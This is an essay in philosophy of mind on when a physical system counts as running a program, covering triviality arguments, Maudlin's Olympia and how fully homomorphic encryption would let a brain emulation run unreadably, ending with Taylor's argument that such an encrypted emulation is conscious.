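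Without the button, the clock would pass, because it goes through its states reliably. A rock would still fail, because slightly different weather would have sent it through different states. Some programs have states that never come up in a given run. Chalmers covers those states by adding a dial, which is anything that stays where someone sets it, so each setting can begin a new series of paired states. He proves that any object with a clock and a dial runs every finite-state automaton that has no inputs. He concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, since each can only follow a fixed sequence from wherever it starts.

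Even the requirement about inputs has a loophole. Suppose a printer attached to the clock records each minute whether anyone pressed the button, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the machine starts in A and the record is 0100, it must have gone to B, back to A, then to B and C. So 0100 can count as C, and every other possible record can be matched to the correct state in the same way. The printer would have printed a different record if someone had pressed the button at a different time, so the clock and printer together pass the test about other inputs. Chalmers admits that results like this are counterintuitive. A device that has a dial, records its inputs and always outputs zero counts as running a program that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero either way.

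He closes most of this loophole with a second condition. The states of a brain or computer have parts, and each part of the computation must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The regions must also affect one another as the computation's rules require. For example, the two switches from the calculation of Φ each copy the other's previous state, so if one starts on and the other off, they swap at every tick. A clock can match this if even minutes count as "first on, second off" and odd minutes as the reverse. But the clock's hand then stands for both switches, so nobody can change one without changing the other. Under the rules, if both switches are on, both stay on, and no time on the clock corresponds to that. Using a dial for the second switch doesn't help, because turning the dial doesn't affect where the hand goes next.

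This condition is very hard to meet for an emulation of a human brain. The system needs a separate region for each simulated neuron, and changing the state of one region must change the others as the corresponding change would in the brain, which is not true of any rock.

Chalmers found one kind of false implementation that still passes. Every part would have to store the complete previous contents of every other part. With only three parts, the system would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. Nothing that large could exist in our universe. Chalmers still thinks such a system shouldn't count as an implementation. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each of the computation's rules, but leaves the details to others.

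The condition may also exclude too much. Ordinary computers move data around in memory as space becomes free, so a simulated neuron may have no fixed region of memory. Chalmers suggests treating the computer as running a more complicated computation, which includes a record of where everything is and contains the emulation's computation. His account applies to an actual emulation only if this suggestion works, and the suggestion makes the account less simple than it first appears.

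### Whether someone has to assign the ones and zeros

Searle thought a stricter definition of computation would probably stop his wall from running WordStar but would leave a deeper problem. He argued that a carburettor is defined by a physical effect, mixing fuel and air, but that nothing in physics is a one or a zero until somebody treats it that way. On his view, people therefore assign computations to objects rather than discovering them there.

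This argument still has supporters. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) concludes that computational structure can't be the basis of consciousness, because it is significant only to an observer. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), a 2026 paper by Lerchner goes further and argues that computation presupposes consciousness.

The argument is partly right, as an electronic gate shows. Suppose the gate's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. If high means 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same hardware is an OR gate. Both descriptions meet Chalmers's conditions, and he accepts that most systems run more than one computation.

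But a functionalist doesn't need to choose how to label the states. Whether the output is high when only one input is high doesn't depend on which numerals people assign. If experience depends on which states cause which others, as Chalmers holds, then renaming the states can't change it. Searle has shown that people choose the labels, but it doesn't follow that they choose the pattern of cause and effect. The wall has the wrong pattern for WordStar under any labels that meet Chalmers's conditions.

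### A waterfall that plays chess

A newer result suggests that causal conditions may be easier to satisfy than Chalmers thought. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes work by Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of the triviality argument. With a suitable translation between physical and computational states, intervening on a physical system can give the right answer to every "what if" question about the computation. Requiring a separate physical region for each part of the computation would exclude many such translations, but this requirement also causes the trouble with computer memory. Another option is to limit how much of the computation the translation itself can perform.

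The philosopher Jack Copeland had already objected that people construct Putnam's pairings by first working out the program's run and then grouping physical states to fit it. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) puts a similar objection in mathematical terms, using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem.

Suppose a waterfall has n possible starting states, s₁ to sₙ, each of which leads to a different final state. Let σ be any rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to n. If we label each starting state sᵢ with i and the final state it leads to with σ(i), the waterfall "computes" σ, which could represent good moves in chess.

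To use the waterfall in a real chess game, a person would have to translate the position on the board into a starting state of the water, and then translate the final state into a move. Making these translations would require the person to work out the good moves themselves. Aaronson conjectures that for every chess program that consults a waterfall, another plays equally well without it, using similar time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing to the game, whether or not anyone is watching it.

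Aaronson points out that computer scientists face the same problem when they compare the difficulty of two tasks. They ask whether someone could do the first task with help from a device that does the second. If the person has enough resources to do the first task alone, the device is irrelevant, and all efficiently solvable tasks count as equally hard. So computer scientists restrict the person's resources, for example to an amount of memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson recommends that philosophers adopt a similar rule, under which the claim that a waterfall's computation is equivalent to a chess program's is meaningful only if the translation between them is too weak to play chess or simulate the waterfall by itself.

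This gives a better answer to the example of the printer attached to the clock. The printer only stores the inputs, so to get the state C from the record 0100, the reader has to do the computing by applying the machine's rules to each digit in turn. This is easy with three states, but getting an emulated brain's states from a record of its inputs would require emulating the brain.

The complexity condition also has weaknesses. Aaronson's claim about waterfalls is a conjecture, and it assumes a reasonable way of writing down the waterfall's states, since a strange enough notation could have the chess moves built in. Complexity theory describes how work grows as a problem gets larger, but a particular brain has a fixed size. Aaronson discusses the same difficulty for chess, where perfect play on an ordinary board might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, which complexity theorists class as a constant. He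 replies that growth rates are usually a good guide to what is feasible. That is good enough for computer science, but a functionalist who uses feasibility to decide whether something is in pain would want an exact limit.

### Hard to apply and hard to find

A translation can be hard to use or hard to discover, and these are separate difficulties. Most people can check that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but few could find the factors from 1,591 alone. The chess translation of the waterfall is hard to use even for someone who has a complete description of it, because every use requires solving a chess problem.

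Suppose the designers of a computer shuffle its 1,000 memory cells and then lose the list of where each one went. There are about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders, so nobody could find the right one by trying them all. Anyone with the list could read the memory in moments. Aaronson doesn't distinguish between finding a translation and using one, but his argument is about the work of using it, however someone got it.

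The difficulty of finding a translation seems irrelevant to experience. Losing the list that translates a computer's states changes nothing inside the computer, and people had toothaches long before anyone knew how to read a brain. An encrypted emulation is the most important case of a translation that is hard to find but easy to use, since its states are easy to read with the secret key and apparently infeasible to read without it. Some philosophers would choose between translations by how short a description each one needs, which is different from how hard it is to find or use.

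### Replays and lookup tables

Suppose engineers store every state of the emulated woman during a minute of toothache and later write those states back into the computer's memory in order. The memory goes through the same states as before, so anyone who could read the original run can also read the replay.

Each state in the original run caused the next, but in the replay every state comes from the recording. If the engineers numb the simulated tooth halfway through, the recorded wincing continues. On Chalmers's account, the replay doesn't run the emulation's program, and he says a videotape of his own life wouldn't be a cognitive system either. The complexity condition excludes the replay only if the translation has to work for every input, as it does in the chess example. The reader would then have to calculate the woman's states for any input that isn't in the recording.

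Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that functionalists can't avoid Putnam's problem this way. He defends the claim that, for a limited time, a rock goes through the steps of one run of a program, which is weaker than the claim that it runs every program. The weaker claim is still a problem for functionalists if only the actual run matters to experience, as it is natural to think. The toothache happens during the run, and it is hard to see how it could depend on what would have happened if someone had numbed the tooth. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) presents this as the part of the problem that remains even if everyone agrees that a videotape computes nothing, since consciousness, unlike computation, seems not to depend on what would have happened.

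The giant lookup table stores a ready-made answer to every input, so it would respond correctly even to inputs it never receives, but it goes through none of the brain's steps. It could not exist in practice, because covering every possible 100-character message in a 30-character alphabet would take 30¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷, entries, far more than there are electrons in the universe. Chalmers was troubled to find that an infinite table might count as running any finite-state automaton with the same behaviour. His condition about parts excludes the table because it has no regions that affect one another as neurons do.

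Aaronson discusses critics of Searle who think the lookup table's size matters. They argue that any program that can hold a conversation and is small enough to exist must represent abstract concepts, learn and reason, while a table needs to do none of this. If they are right, whether a program is conscious could depend on whether its size grows polynomially or exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson finds this idea extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. The critics' reasoning suggests that size is only a sign of how a program is organised inside. A compact program has no room to store all the answers, so it needs a complex inner organisation to produce them, and on a functionalist view that organisation, rather than size, would matter for consciousness.

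### Maudlin's idle machinery

The philosopher Tim Maudlin accepts that a system runs a program only if it would also respond correctly to inputs it doesn't actually receive, and he uses this requirement to argue against functionalism. As *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* points out, his argument doesn't depend on Putnam's claim that everything runs every program, so refuting that claim isn't enough to answer him.

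*Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin, 1989) begins with a machine called Klara, which runs a program that supposedly gives it a toothache. Klara may be made of clockwork, and its memory is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Maudlin chooses one starting pattern and rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara visits them. If Klara returns to a trough, a pipe connects that trough to a duplicate further along the row.

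Maudlin then describes a simpler machine, Olympia. An arm moves along the row from left to right, filling and emptying troughs as Klara would have done. The arm alone computes nothing of interest, since it would do the same whatever the troughs contained. So Maudlin puts a float in each trough and chains it to a spare copy of Klara, held still by a block of wood. If the water in a trough isn't at the expected level when the arm arrives, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block. The arm then stops and that copy of Klara takes over. Olympia now does what Klara would do with any starting pattern, but with the expected pattern the floats never move and all the copies stay still.

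The argument goes like this:

1. Any machine that runs the program on the expected pattern has a toothache.
2. A machine that performs no interesting computation has no experiences.
3. Something that stays still and has no effect on a machine cannot make a difference to whether the machine has an experience.
4. With the copies of Klara attached, Olympia runs the program, and without them it performs no interesting computation.
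5. On the expected pattern, the copies stay still and have no effect on the rest of Olympia.
6. So, by premises 1, 2 and 4, the copies make the difference between a toothache and no experience, but by premises 3 and 5 they cannot.

Computational functionalists accept the first premise, and Maudlin thinks they would give up the point of their theory if they rejected the second. To illustrate the third, he imagines hanging a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy. A copy would jam if it started, so Olympia no longer runs the program. On the functionalist view, the metal has ended the toothache without touching anything. Likewise, if the chains rusted until they were too weak to pull out the blocks, the toothache would vanish at that moment while the arm moved exactly as before.

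The third premise is stronger than ordinary supervenience. A rusty chain differs physically from a sound one, so a physicalist can consistently say that the rust ends the toothache. Maudlin needs the premise that experience depends only on what is active at the time. He supports it with the example of a pinball machine, where removing pins that the ball never touches leaves the ball taking the same path for the same reasons. He adds that if two recordings showed every neuron in a brain firing in the same way, researchers would infer the same experience, even if someone had cut an unused synapse after the first recording.

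I think the third premise is very plausible, and functionalists are badly placed to reject it. The neuron-replacement argument persuades people because it seems incredible that experience could disappear when nothing relevant has changed in how the brain works. Functionalists who reject the premise can't rely on that reaction, because they have to say that an untouched piece of metal can remove a toothache.

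*Conscious Computations*, a reply by the philosopher Valerie Hardcastle, says that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the actual computation. One could develop this by counting only the steps a machine actually takes, so that the idle copies no longer matter. But that makes it harder to say why a replay isn't conscious, since the replay goes through the same states.

Kanai and Ma have a more promising answer. They agree that a conscious system must be able to respond differently to different inputs, but they also require the parts that give it this ability to be active in the actual run. In their example, a machine reads and rewrites a memory register at every step. Changing the register would change what the machine does next, and the register also helps to produce what it is doing now. Olympia fails this test because the copies of Klara are idle, so it lacks the relevant structure with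 or without the piece of metal. A replay fails because it can't respond differently to different inputs.

The table compares what these accounts imply about whether each system runs the brain's program in the way that matters for consciousness.

| System | Any pairing will do | Chalmers's conditions | Limit on the translation's work | Kanai and Ma's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock or clock | Yes | No | No | No |
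| Replay | Yes | No | No, if the translation must cover other inputs | No |
| Giant lookup table | Yes | No | No, because the reader would have to calculate the neurons' states | Only if it contains the same mechanism |
| Olympia | Yes | Apparently yes, unless each rule needs a uniform mechanism | Yes, given a list of the state that each position of the arm stands for | No |
| Plain emulation | Yes | Yes, if data can move around in memory | Yes | Yes, if the simulated neurons are active parts |

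Maudlin argues that running a program can't be enough for consciousness, but he allows that it may be necessary, and that a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious. Olympia lacks parts that affect one another as it runs. In a plain emulation, the stored state of each neuron does affect the others, although a processor carries the effects. A functionalist can therefore add Kanai and Ma's requirement, deny that Olympia has a toothache, and still believe that the emulation has one.

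Defining exactly what counts as idle is harder. Many neurons are silent at any given moment. A program that updates all of them at every step keeps them active in Kanai and Ma's sense, but a programmer can save time by skipping any neuron that has received no signal, without changing how the simulated brain fires. If the skipped neurons count as idle, this routine optimization could change what the emulation experiences. If they don't, Kanai and Ma need to explain how the skipped neurons differ from the motionless copies of Klara.

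## How a computer can calculate on data it cannot read

A computer that holds an ordinary encrypted file can store it and copy it, but without the secret key it can't do anything useful with the data inside. Homomorphic encryption removes this restriction. Let Enc stand for encrypting, Dec for decrypting, and Eval for carrying out a calculation f on ciphertexts. The scheme is homomorphic for f if

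Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x)

Decrypting the result of a calculation on ciphertexts gives the result of the same calculation on the plaintexts. If x is the state of an emulated brain and f(x) is its state one millisecond later, someone with the key can decrypt the computer's output and read that later state.

In 1978, the cryptographers Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested that every calculation might be possible on encrypted data, but they could not find a secure method. Gentry described the first one in his 2009 Stanford doctoral thesis, *A fully homomorphic encryption scheme*. A fully homomorphic scheme handles any calculation that a computer can do efficiently.

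The equation alone does not require the computer to calculate anything. Eval could attach the instruction "apply f" to the ciphertext and leave the calculation to whoever decrypts it. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* excludes this trick by requiring that a result take no longer to decrypt than a fresh ciphertext, however long the calculation was. This requirement, called compactness, is important for an emulation because Aaronson's condition on implementation rules out translations that do the computing themselves, as with the waterfall that plays chess. Under a compact scheme, decrypting a brain state after a simulated year takes no more work than after a simulated millisecond, so the machine must have done the computing.

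### Adding and multiplying hidden bits

The simplest scheme to follow uses only whole numbers. van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, take an odd number p as the secret key. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, one picks a small whole number r and a large one q at random and calculates

c = m + 2r + pq

To read the bit, one divides c by p and checks whether the remainder is odd or even:

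m = (c mod p) mod 2

This works because dividing by p removes pq and leaves m + 2r, which is odd exactly when m is 1. The remainder here is the signed distance from the nearest multiple of p, so it lies between −p/2 and p/2.

If p = 1001, r = 3 and q = 5, the bit 1 becomes 1 + 6 + 5005 = 5012. With the same p but r = 2 and q = 7, it becomes 1 + 4 + 7007 = 7012. Someone who doesn't know p can still add and multiply these two numbers.

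| Number | Remainder | Decrypts to | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5012 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 7012 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum: 12,024 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Product: 35,144,144 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Square of the product: about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 224 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the ciphertexts gives the "exclusive or" of the bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Multiplying them gives "and", which is 1 only if both bits are 1. Adding 1 to a ciphertext gives "not", which turns a hidden 0 into a 1 and a hidden 1 into a 0. Engineers can build any digital circuit from these operations.

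The last row of the table gives the wrong answer because the remainder, which cryptographers call the noise of a ciphertext, grew too large. Adding the two ciphertexts added their noise (7 + 5 = 12), and multiplying them multiplied it (7 × 5 = 35). Squaring the product should leave a noise of 35² = 1225, but that is more than p, so dividing by p leaves 1225 − 1001 = 224. Because 224 is even, the result decrypts to 0 instead of 1. Decryption is reliable only while the noise stays below half of p, which is about 500 here.

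Without the noise, anyone could find the key. The two ciphertexts of 0 would be 5005 and 7007, and Euclid's algorithm for finding greatest common divisors would give the key, 1001, in three steps. Applied to the noisy ciphertexts, 5012 and 7012, the same algorithm gives 4, which doesn't help. The scheme is secure only if it is hard to find a number from a list of its near-multiples.

### Removing the noise without the key

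Real keys are much longer than 1001. Gentry bases the suggested sizes on a security parameter λ, which sets how hard the scheme should be to break. The noise starts at λ binary digits, the key has λ², and q has λ⁵. For λ = 128, the key is 16,384 digits long, and one encrypted bit fills about 4 gigabytes. Even so, the noise outgrows the key once a calculation multiplies more than about 127 fresh ciphertexts together. Computing an emulated brain's state from its earlier states takes far longer chains of multiplication.

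Decrypting a bit and encrypting it again would reduce the noise, but it would require the secret key and expose the bit. In Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, the computer performs the decryption as another calculation on ciphertexts.

1. The computer has a noisy encryption of a bit under key A. It also has key A itself, encrypted under key B.
2. It encrypts the noisy ciphertext again under key B, which needs only the public part of that key. The bit now has two layers of encryption.
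3. It applies the decryption formula to the doubly encrypted bit and the encrypted copy of key A. This removes the inner layer.
4. The result is an encryption of the same bit under key B. The old noise is gone, and the new noise comes only from step 3.

Gentry compares this to a jeweller who gives her workers gold in a locked box with gloves built into it. The gloves stiffen after a minute of use, so the worker then puts the box inside a second one, which already contains the key to the first, and uses the second box's gloves to unlock the first and carry on. The worker never touches the gold directly, just as the bit is never readable during bootstrapping.

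The method works if decryption is simple enough that the computer can run it, plus one more gate, before the new noise gets too large. The computer can then repeat the cycle indefinitely. In the integer scheme described above, decryption is slightly too complicated because it means dividing a very long number by p. Gentry simplifies it by having the owner of the key publish a long list of fractions. A few of them add up almost exactly to 1/p, give or take an even number, and the owner keeps secret which ones they are. Decryption then amounts to adding a few numbers. This requires the further assumption that nobody can efficiently pick out the right fractions from the list.

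### Running a brain program on ciphertexts

To run an emulation this way, engineers first write one time step of it as a circuit of logic gates. This is always possible, and the number of gates is not much larger than the number of steps in the original program. They then replace every "exclusive or" with an addition of ciphertexts and every "and" with a multiplication, and add bootstrapping where needed to reduce the noise. The computer runs this circuit on the encrypted brain state, then uses each output as the input for the next time step.

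Some ordinary programming methods stop working. A program usually chooses what to do next by looking at a value, and here the computer can't look. In Shiu's fly model, for example, a neuron fires and resets if its voltage V crosses a threshold. An encrypted version has to calculate both possibilities and combine them. Let f be an encrypted bit that is 1 if the neuron fires. The neuron's next voltage is then

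V_next = f × V_reset + (1 − f) × V

The computer does the same additions and multiplications whether or not the neuron fires, and f selects the right answer without anyone seeing it. Loops have the same difficulty. A program can't stop when an encrypted value reaches some target, so the programmer has to fix the number of rounds in advance (Kholod, Polyakov and Schlottke-Lakemper, 2024, *Secure numerical simulations using fully homomorphic encryption*).

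The computer also cannot save time by skipping data that doesn't affect the result. Gentry notes that if it left half of the ciphertexts untouched, an observer would learn that they were irrelevant. An encrypted emulation therefore cannot skip silent neurons, the shortcut that raised a problem for Kanai and Ma's account of idle parts. To keep its activity secret, it has to update those neurons exactly as it updates active ones.

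The brain's wiring may need to be hidden as well, because connection strengths presumably store much of what a person remembers. Leaving them readable would reveal a lot about the person even if their current thoughts were secret. Gentry points out that one can encrypt a description of the program and supply it as data to a general-purpose circuit. For an emulation, the connection strengths, the rules for the neurons and the simulated room around the person can all be encrypted. The emulation can then run without any input or output, and without anyone using the secret key.

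Hiding which neurons connect to each other takes a lot of computation. The simplest method treats every pair as a possible connection, with a strength of zero for most of them. The neurons in the fly brain map make about 19 billion ordered pairs, nearly 400 times the number of synapses. Circuits that sort encrypted messages by their encrypted addresses could avoid most of this wasted computation, but they would need more computation for each message.

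An observer still learns how large the program is and how many steps it has run. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs language models on encrypted questions, and states that the method does not conceal the size of the input or the design of the model. It also notes that encryption doesn't guarantee that the computer does the calculation correctly. Someone without the key could stop an encrypted emulation, copy it, or restart it from an earlier state. They could also alter it without knowing what they had changed. For example, adding 1 to the ciphertext 5012 gives 5013, which decrypts to 0 instead of 1.

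### How slow it is

Most of the fastest systems for this kind of work now use a scheme called CKKS, which packs tens of thousands of decimal numbers into one ciphertext and operates on all of them together, rather than encrypting one bit at a time. Each number affects the whole ciphertext, so if engineers packed an emulation this way, no separate piece of memory would hold the encrypted state of a single neuron. This would make Chalmers's condition about separate regions harder to apply than in a scheme with one ciphertext for each bit.

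CKKS is also approximate. In tests by Kholod and colleagues, ordinary operations caused tiny errors, but bootstrapping raised them to about one part in a million. That is still much smaller than the gap between the thousand or so voltage levels that a noisy neuron might distinguish. If the encrypted emulation must match the unencrypted one exactly, engineers can use an exact scheme such as the integer one.

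The same tests are the closest of these speed measurements to an encrypted emulation, because they update a simulated physical system, a wave moving at constant speed, step by step. On a single processor thread, each step took 5 to 21 seconds with encryption and 0.7 to 69 millionths of a second without it. Encryption therefore made the simulation 300,000 to 7 million times slower, depending on the method and whether the wave moved in one or two dimensions. One bootstrapping operation took about 2,500 times as long as an addition.

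Graphics processors do better on language models. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 43 seconds to process a prompt with Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on several processors. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes about six minutes to process a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a single Nvidia H100 chip. An earlier method took 1,651.9 seconds, 4.51 times as long. In *TurboFHE* (2026), You, Yang and colleagues report 94.5 seconds on one H100 for a prompt with 128 encrypted tokens, and 25.3 seconds on eight.

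To see how much encryption slows the model, one can estimate the unencrypted time. The model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10¹² for the whole prompt. If an H100 performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, this takes a hundredth of a second, and encryption makes it roughly 9,000 times slower. This estimate is within the range of thousands to tens of thousands of times that Slashdot, a technology news site, gives for ordinary processors.

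Encryption would probably slow down a brain emulation more than a language model. Jayashankar and colleagues leave the language model's parameters unencrypted, and Kholod and colleagues found that multiplying two ciphertexts takes about six times as long as multiplying a ciphertext by a readable number. Language models also consist mostly of large, regular blocks of multiplication, which suit packed ciphertexts, whereas a brain's wiring is irregular. A slowdown of 10,000 to a million times is therefore a reasonable guess, and hiding the wiring could increase it.

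Suppose a future computer could run an unencrypted emulation of a human brain in real time. If encryption made the emulation 10,000 times slower, the same computer would take about a week to emulate one minute of toothache. If it made the emulation a million times slower, that minute would take almost two years. Keeping up with real time would require 10,000 to a million such computers. If each drew 20 megawatts, as a very large supercomputer does today, they would draw 200 gigawatts to 20 terawatts in total. Humanity uses energy of all kinds at a rate of about 20 terawatts.

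Memory would be a smaller obstacle. Kholod and colleagues describe a 64-megabyte ciphertext that can hold about 65,000 numbers, or about a kilobyte per number. The fly brain's 50 million synapses would fit into 50 gigabytes, which a good server can hold. A human brain is often said to have around 100 trillion synapses, and would need about 100 petabytes.

Special chips may reduce the slowdown. The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption, cryptography's holy grail, inching closer to mainstream use* reports that in 2026 Intel demonstrated a chip called Heracles that computes on encrypted data about 5,000 times faster than Intel's best general-purpose processors. If a gain that large held for a whole emulation, a slowdown of a million would shrink to 200. Even without such chips, encryption multiplies the work of each gate by a factor that depends on the security parameter, not on how long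 the emulation runs. The extra work makes encrypted brain emulations impractical for now, but it is no reason to think them impossible in principle.

### What an observer cannot work out

Someone who watches the hardware closely enough can see every operation the machine performs and every number it produces. Encryption is secure if they can't learn anything from this with a feasible amount of computing. Cryptographers make the idea precise with a game. The attacker writes two messages of the same length, receives an encryption of one of them, chosen at random, and guesses which it is. The scheme is secure if every efficient method of guessing is right with a probability of at most

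1/2 + ε

where ε shrinks faster than 1/λᵏ for every fixed k as the security parameter λ grows.

Under this standard, an attacker could have two readable brain states on file, one of the woman with toothache and one of her enjoying a swim, and still be unable to tell which of them an encrypted copy came from. Encrypting both files and looking for a match wouldn't help, because every message has a huge number of possible ciphertexts, just as 5012 and 7012 both stand for 1. For the schemes behind the speed records, cryptographers expect an even stronger property: no efficient test can distinguish a ciphertext from random numbers.

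Nobody has proved that any of these schemes is secure. CKKS and its relatives depend on a problem known as learning with errors. Someone has a secret list of numbers s₁ to sₙ and publishes many equations of the form

b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + e (mod Q)

The numbers a₁ to aₙ are random and public, and e is a small error that stays secret. Without the errors, anyone could find the secret using the school method for simultaneous equations, but each step of that method combines the errors, which soon grow large enough to hide the answer. Geometrically, the task amounts to finding the point of a regular grid, or lattice, nearest to a given point in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more. Cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can do this. CKKS uses a variant with polynomials in place of single numbers.

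The integer scheme depends on a different assumption, about near-multiples. The cryptographer Oded Regev had proved that breaking a typical key in a similar scheme is as hard as solving the worst cases of a lattice problem. Van Dijk and colleagues say his proof does not seem to apply to their scheme.

Quantum computers would break many older public-key schemes, because Shor's algorithm lets them efficiently factor large numbers and solve a related problem about logarithms. The algorithm works by finding a hidden repeating pattern, and nobody has found a similar method for lattice problems. In 2002, van Dam, Hallgren and Ip showed that a quantum computer could break any fully homomorphic scheme of a certain kind. Aaronson explained in *My long, complexity-theoretic journey*, when Gentry's scheme appeared in 2009, that their attack needs each message to have only one ciphertext, or at least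 an easy way to recognise an encryption of zeros, and Gentry's scheme offers neither. Kholod and colleagues state flatly that the lattice problem is infeasible even for quantum computers, but the evidence is only that years of searching have not produced an efficient attack.

A proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that encryption is secure either. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check efficiently. If the two classes were the same, anyone could find the secret key efficiently, because a guess at the key is easy to check. So secure public-key encryption requires P ≠ NP. But P ≠ NP means only that some cases of some problems are hard, and encryption needs hard cases that people can produce on demand, along with a key that makes them easy to solve.

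Aaronson lists the possibilities that remain open, using names given by the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo. In "Heuristica", P ≠ NP but nobody can find the hard cases. In "Pessiland", hard cases are easy to find but useless for cryptography. In "Minicrypt", two people who already share a secret key can communicate securely, but public-key encryption is impossible. Public-key encryption works only in "Cryptomania". The encrypted emulation is possible only in a world like Cryptomania, and most cryptographers work on the assumption that we live in one.

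### The copy of the key that stays in the machine

Running an encrypted emulation requires evaluation keys, which are public data that let the machine calculate on ciphertexts. In CKKS, decrypting the product of two ciphertexts requires the square of the secret key. The machine uses an encryption of that square under the original key to convert the product into a ciphertext that the original key can decrypt. Bootstrapping also requires an encryption of the secret key itself. Jayashankar and colleagues put the total size of the evaluation keys for a typical machine-learning task at 10 to 50 gigabytes.

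Publishing a key encrypted under itself is safe only if the scheme has a property called circular security. Gentry says that no attack is known for most schemes, but that circular security is usually difficult to prove. He compares an insecure scheme to a strange lock that someone could open from outside by using gloves to turn a key locked inside the box. His first solution avoids the risk by using a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next, but the chain has to grow with the length of the calculation. An emulation that runs indefinitely therefore needs a single key encrypted under itself.

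If the owner erases every readable copy of the secret key while the emulation is running, the machine continues, because it never used a readable copy. It still needs the evaluation key to bootstrap, and that key contains an encrypted copy of the secret key.

Anyone can also use the public data to test a guess at the secret key, by putting the guess into the published equations and checking whether all the errors are small. With standard settings, it is overwhelmingly likely that only the true key passes, whereas in some other ciphers one ciphertext can have two sensible readings under two keys. Someone with unlimited computing power could therefore recover the key from the machine's physical state alone, by trying every possibility.

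Kholod and colleagues set their scheme to 128-bit security, which means that the best known attacks take about 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, steps. A computer that took 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 10¹³ years, nearly 800 times the present age of the universe. A better algorithm could shorten the attack considerably without any change to the machine that runs the emulation.

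## The encrypted emulation with its key near, far away and destroyed

Andrew Drucker, a former student of Aaronson's, came up with the idea of encrypting an emulated brain, and Aaronson described it in his 2014 talk. Suppose someone simulates your brain under fully homomorphic encryption and hides the only copy of the secret key in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer seems to be turning random strings into other random strings. Aaronson asked whether the computer would be producing your consciousness.

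Aaronson was questioning the view that if people are conscious, so is any sufficiently accurate computer simulation of them. Many scientists find this too obvious to argue for, but Aaronson thinks it seems obvious only until someone asks what "sufficiently accurate" covers. If it covers a heavily encrypted simulation, perhaps it also covers a giant lookup table, and then a lookup table that nobody consults. The physicist Max Tegmark asks why a simulation has to run at all, rather than merely exist as a piece of mathematics. The digits of π presumably contain a description of everyone's life, but few people think they might be living in π. Someone who thinks the encrypted emulation is conscious needs a reason not to say the same of a simulation that exists only as mathematics.

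### When the experience would happen

Suppose a woman encrypts an emulation of her brain and sends it to a company, which runs it for a simulated year and returns the final state, which she decrypts with her key. If the emulation had experiences, they might have occurred while the company's machine was running or only when she used the key. It might also matter whether someone decrypted every step along the way.

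Decryption is unlikely to produce a year of experience. If each step covers a millisecond, the year contains about 32 billion steps, and she decrypts only the last. This gives her a brain state with a year of new memories, but because the scheme is compact, the company's machine did all the computing that produced them. If she decrypted every state and left the encrypted copies in place, the run would be unchanged and she would have a readable record of it. That record is like the replay of the toothache, in which no state causes the next. Someone who claims that using the key makes the earlier run conscious in retrospect would have to accept that whether a toothache hurt in March depends on what someone did in December.

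The emulated woman could know her own thoughts without having the key, just as people notice a pain without decoding their neurons. When she notices a pain, the machine calculates an encrypted state of noticing from an encrypted state of pain. Both states are encrypted under the same key, so the machine doesn't need to decrypt either one.

### Taylor's argument

*Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, by Jessica Taylor (posting as jessicata, 2025), gives the fullest argument that the encrypted emulation is conscious. The first four of its eleven steps set out assumptions, including that each physical state in our universe comes with exactly one mental state. Steps 5 to 9 concern the emulation and its key.

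| Step | Taylor's main reason | What someone who rejects it has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 5. A computer running a program, such as a brain emulation, can be conscious | Physics probably contains nothing that a computer can't simulate, and experience would otherwise have to fade or vanish as chips replaced neurons | Brains do something no computer can simulate, or consciousness requires a particular material |
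| 6. Homomorphic encryption can resist all the computing power that physics allows | Cryptographers generally believe that schemes based on lattices can resist quantum computers | Some physical device could efficiently break every such scheme |
| 7. A conscious program stays conscious under encryption if the key is at hand | Encryption is one more layer between the program and the hardware | Computers can be conscious, but not while encrypted, even with the key beside them |
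| 8. Moving the key up to a light year away changes nothing | No single centimetre could make the difference | Consciousness stops at some distance, or diminishes with distance, without any effect on behaviour |
| 9. Destroying the distant key changes nothing | Experience here can't depend directly on unobservable events a light year away | Consciousness depends on distant events that make no physical difference to the machine |

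Taylor also supports steps 5 and 7 by arguing that if we knew no computer could be conscious, we would know that we weren't living in a computer simulation, and she finds it presumptuous to claim to know that on philosophical grounds. This argument is weak, because anyone who knows that rocks aren't conscious can infer that they themselves aren't a rock, and nobody thinks that presumptuous. A biological naturalist can likewise infer that they aren't a program.

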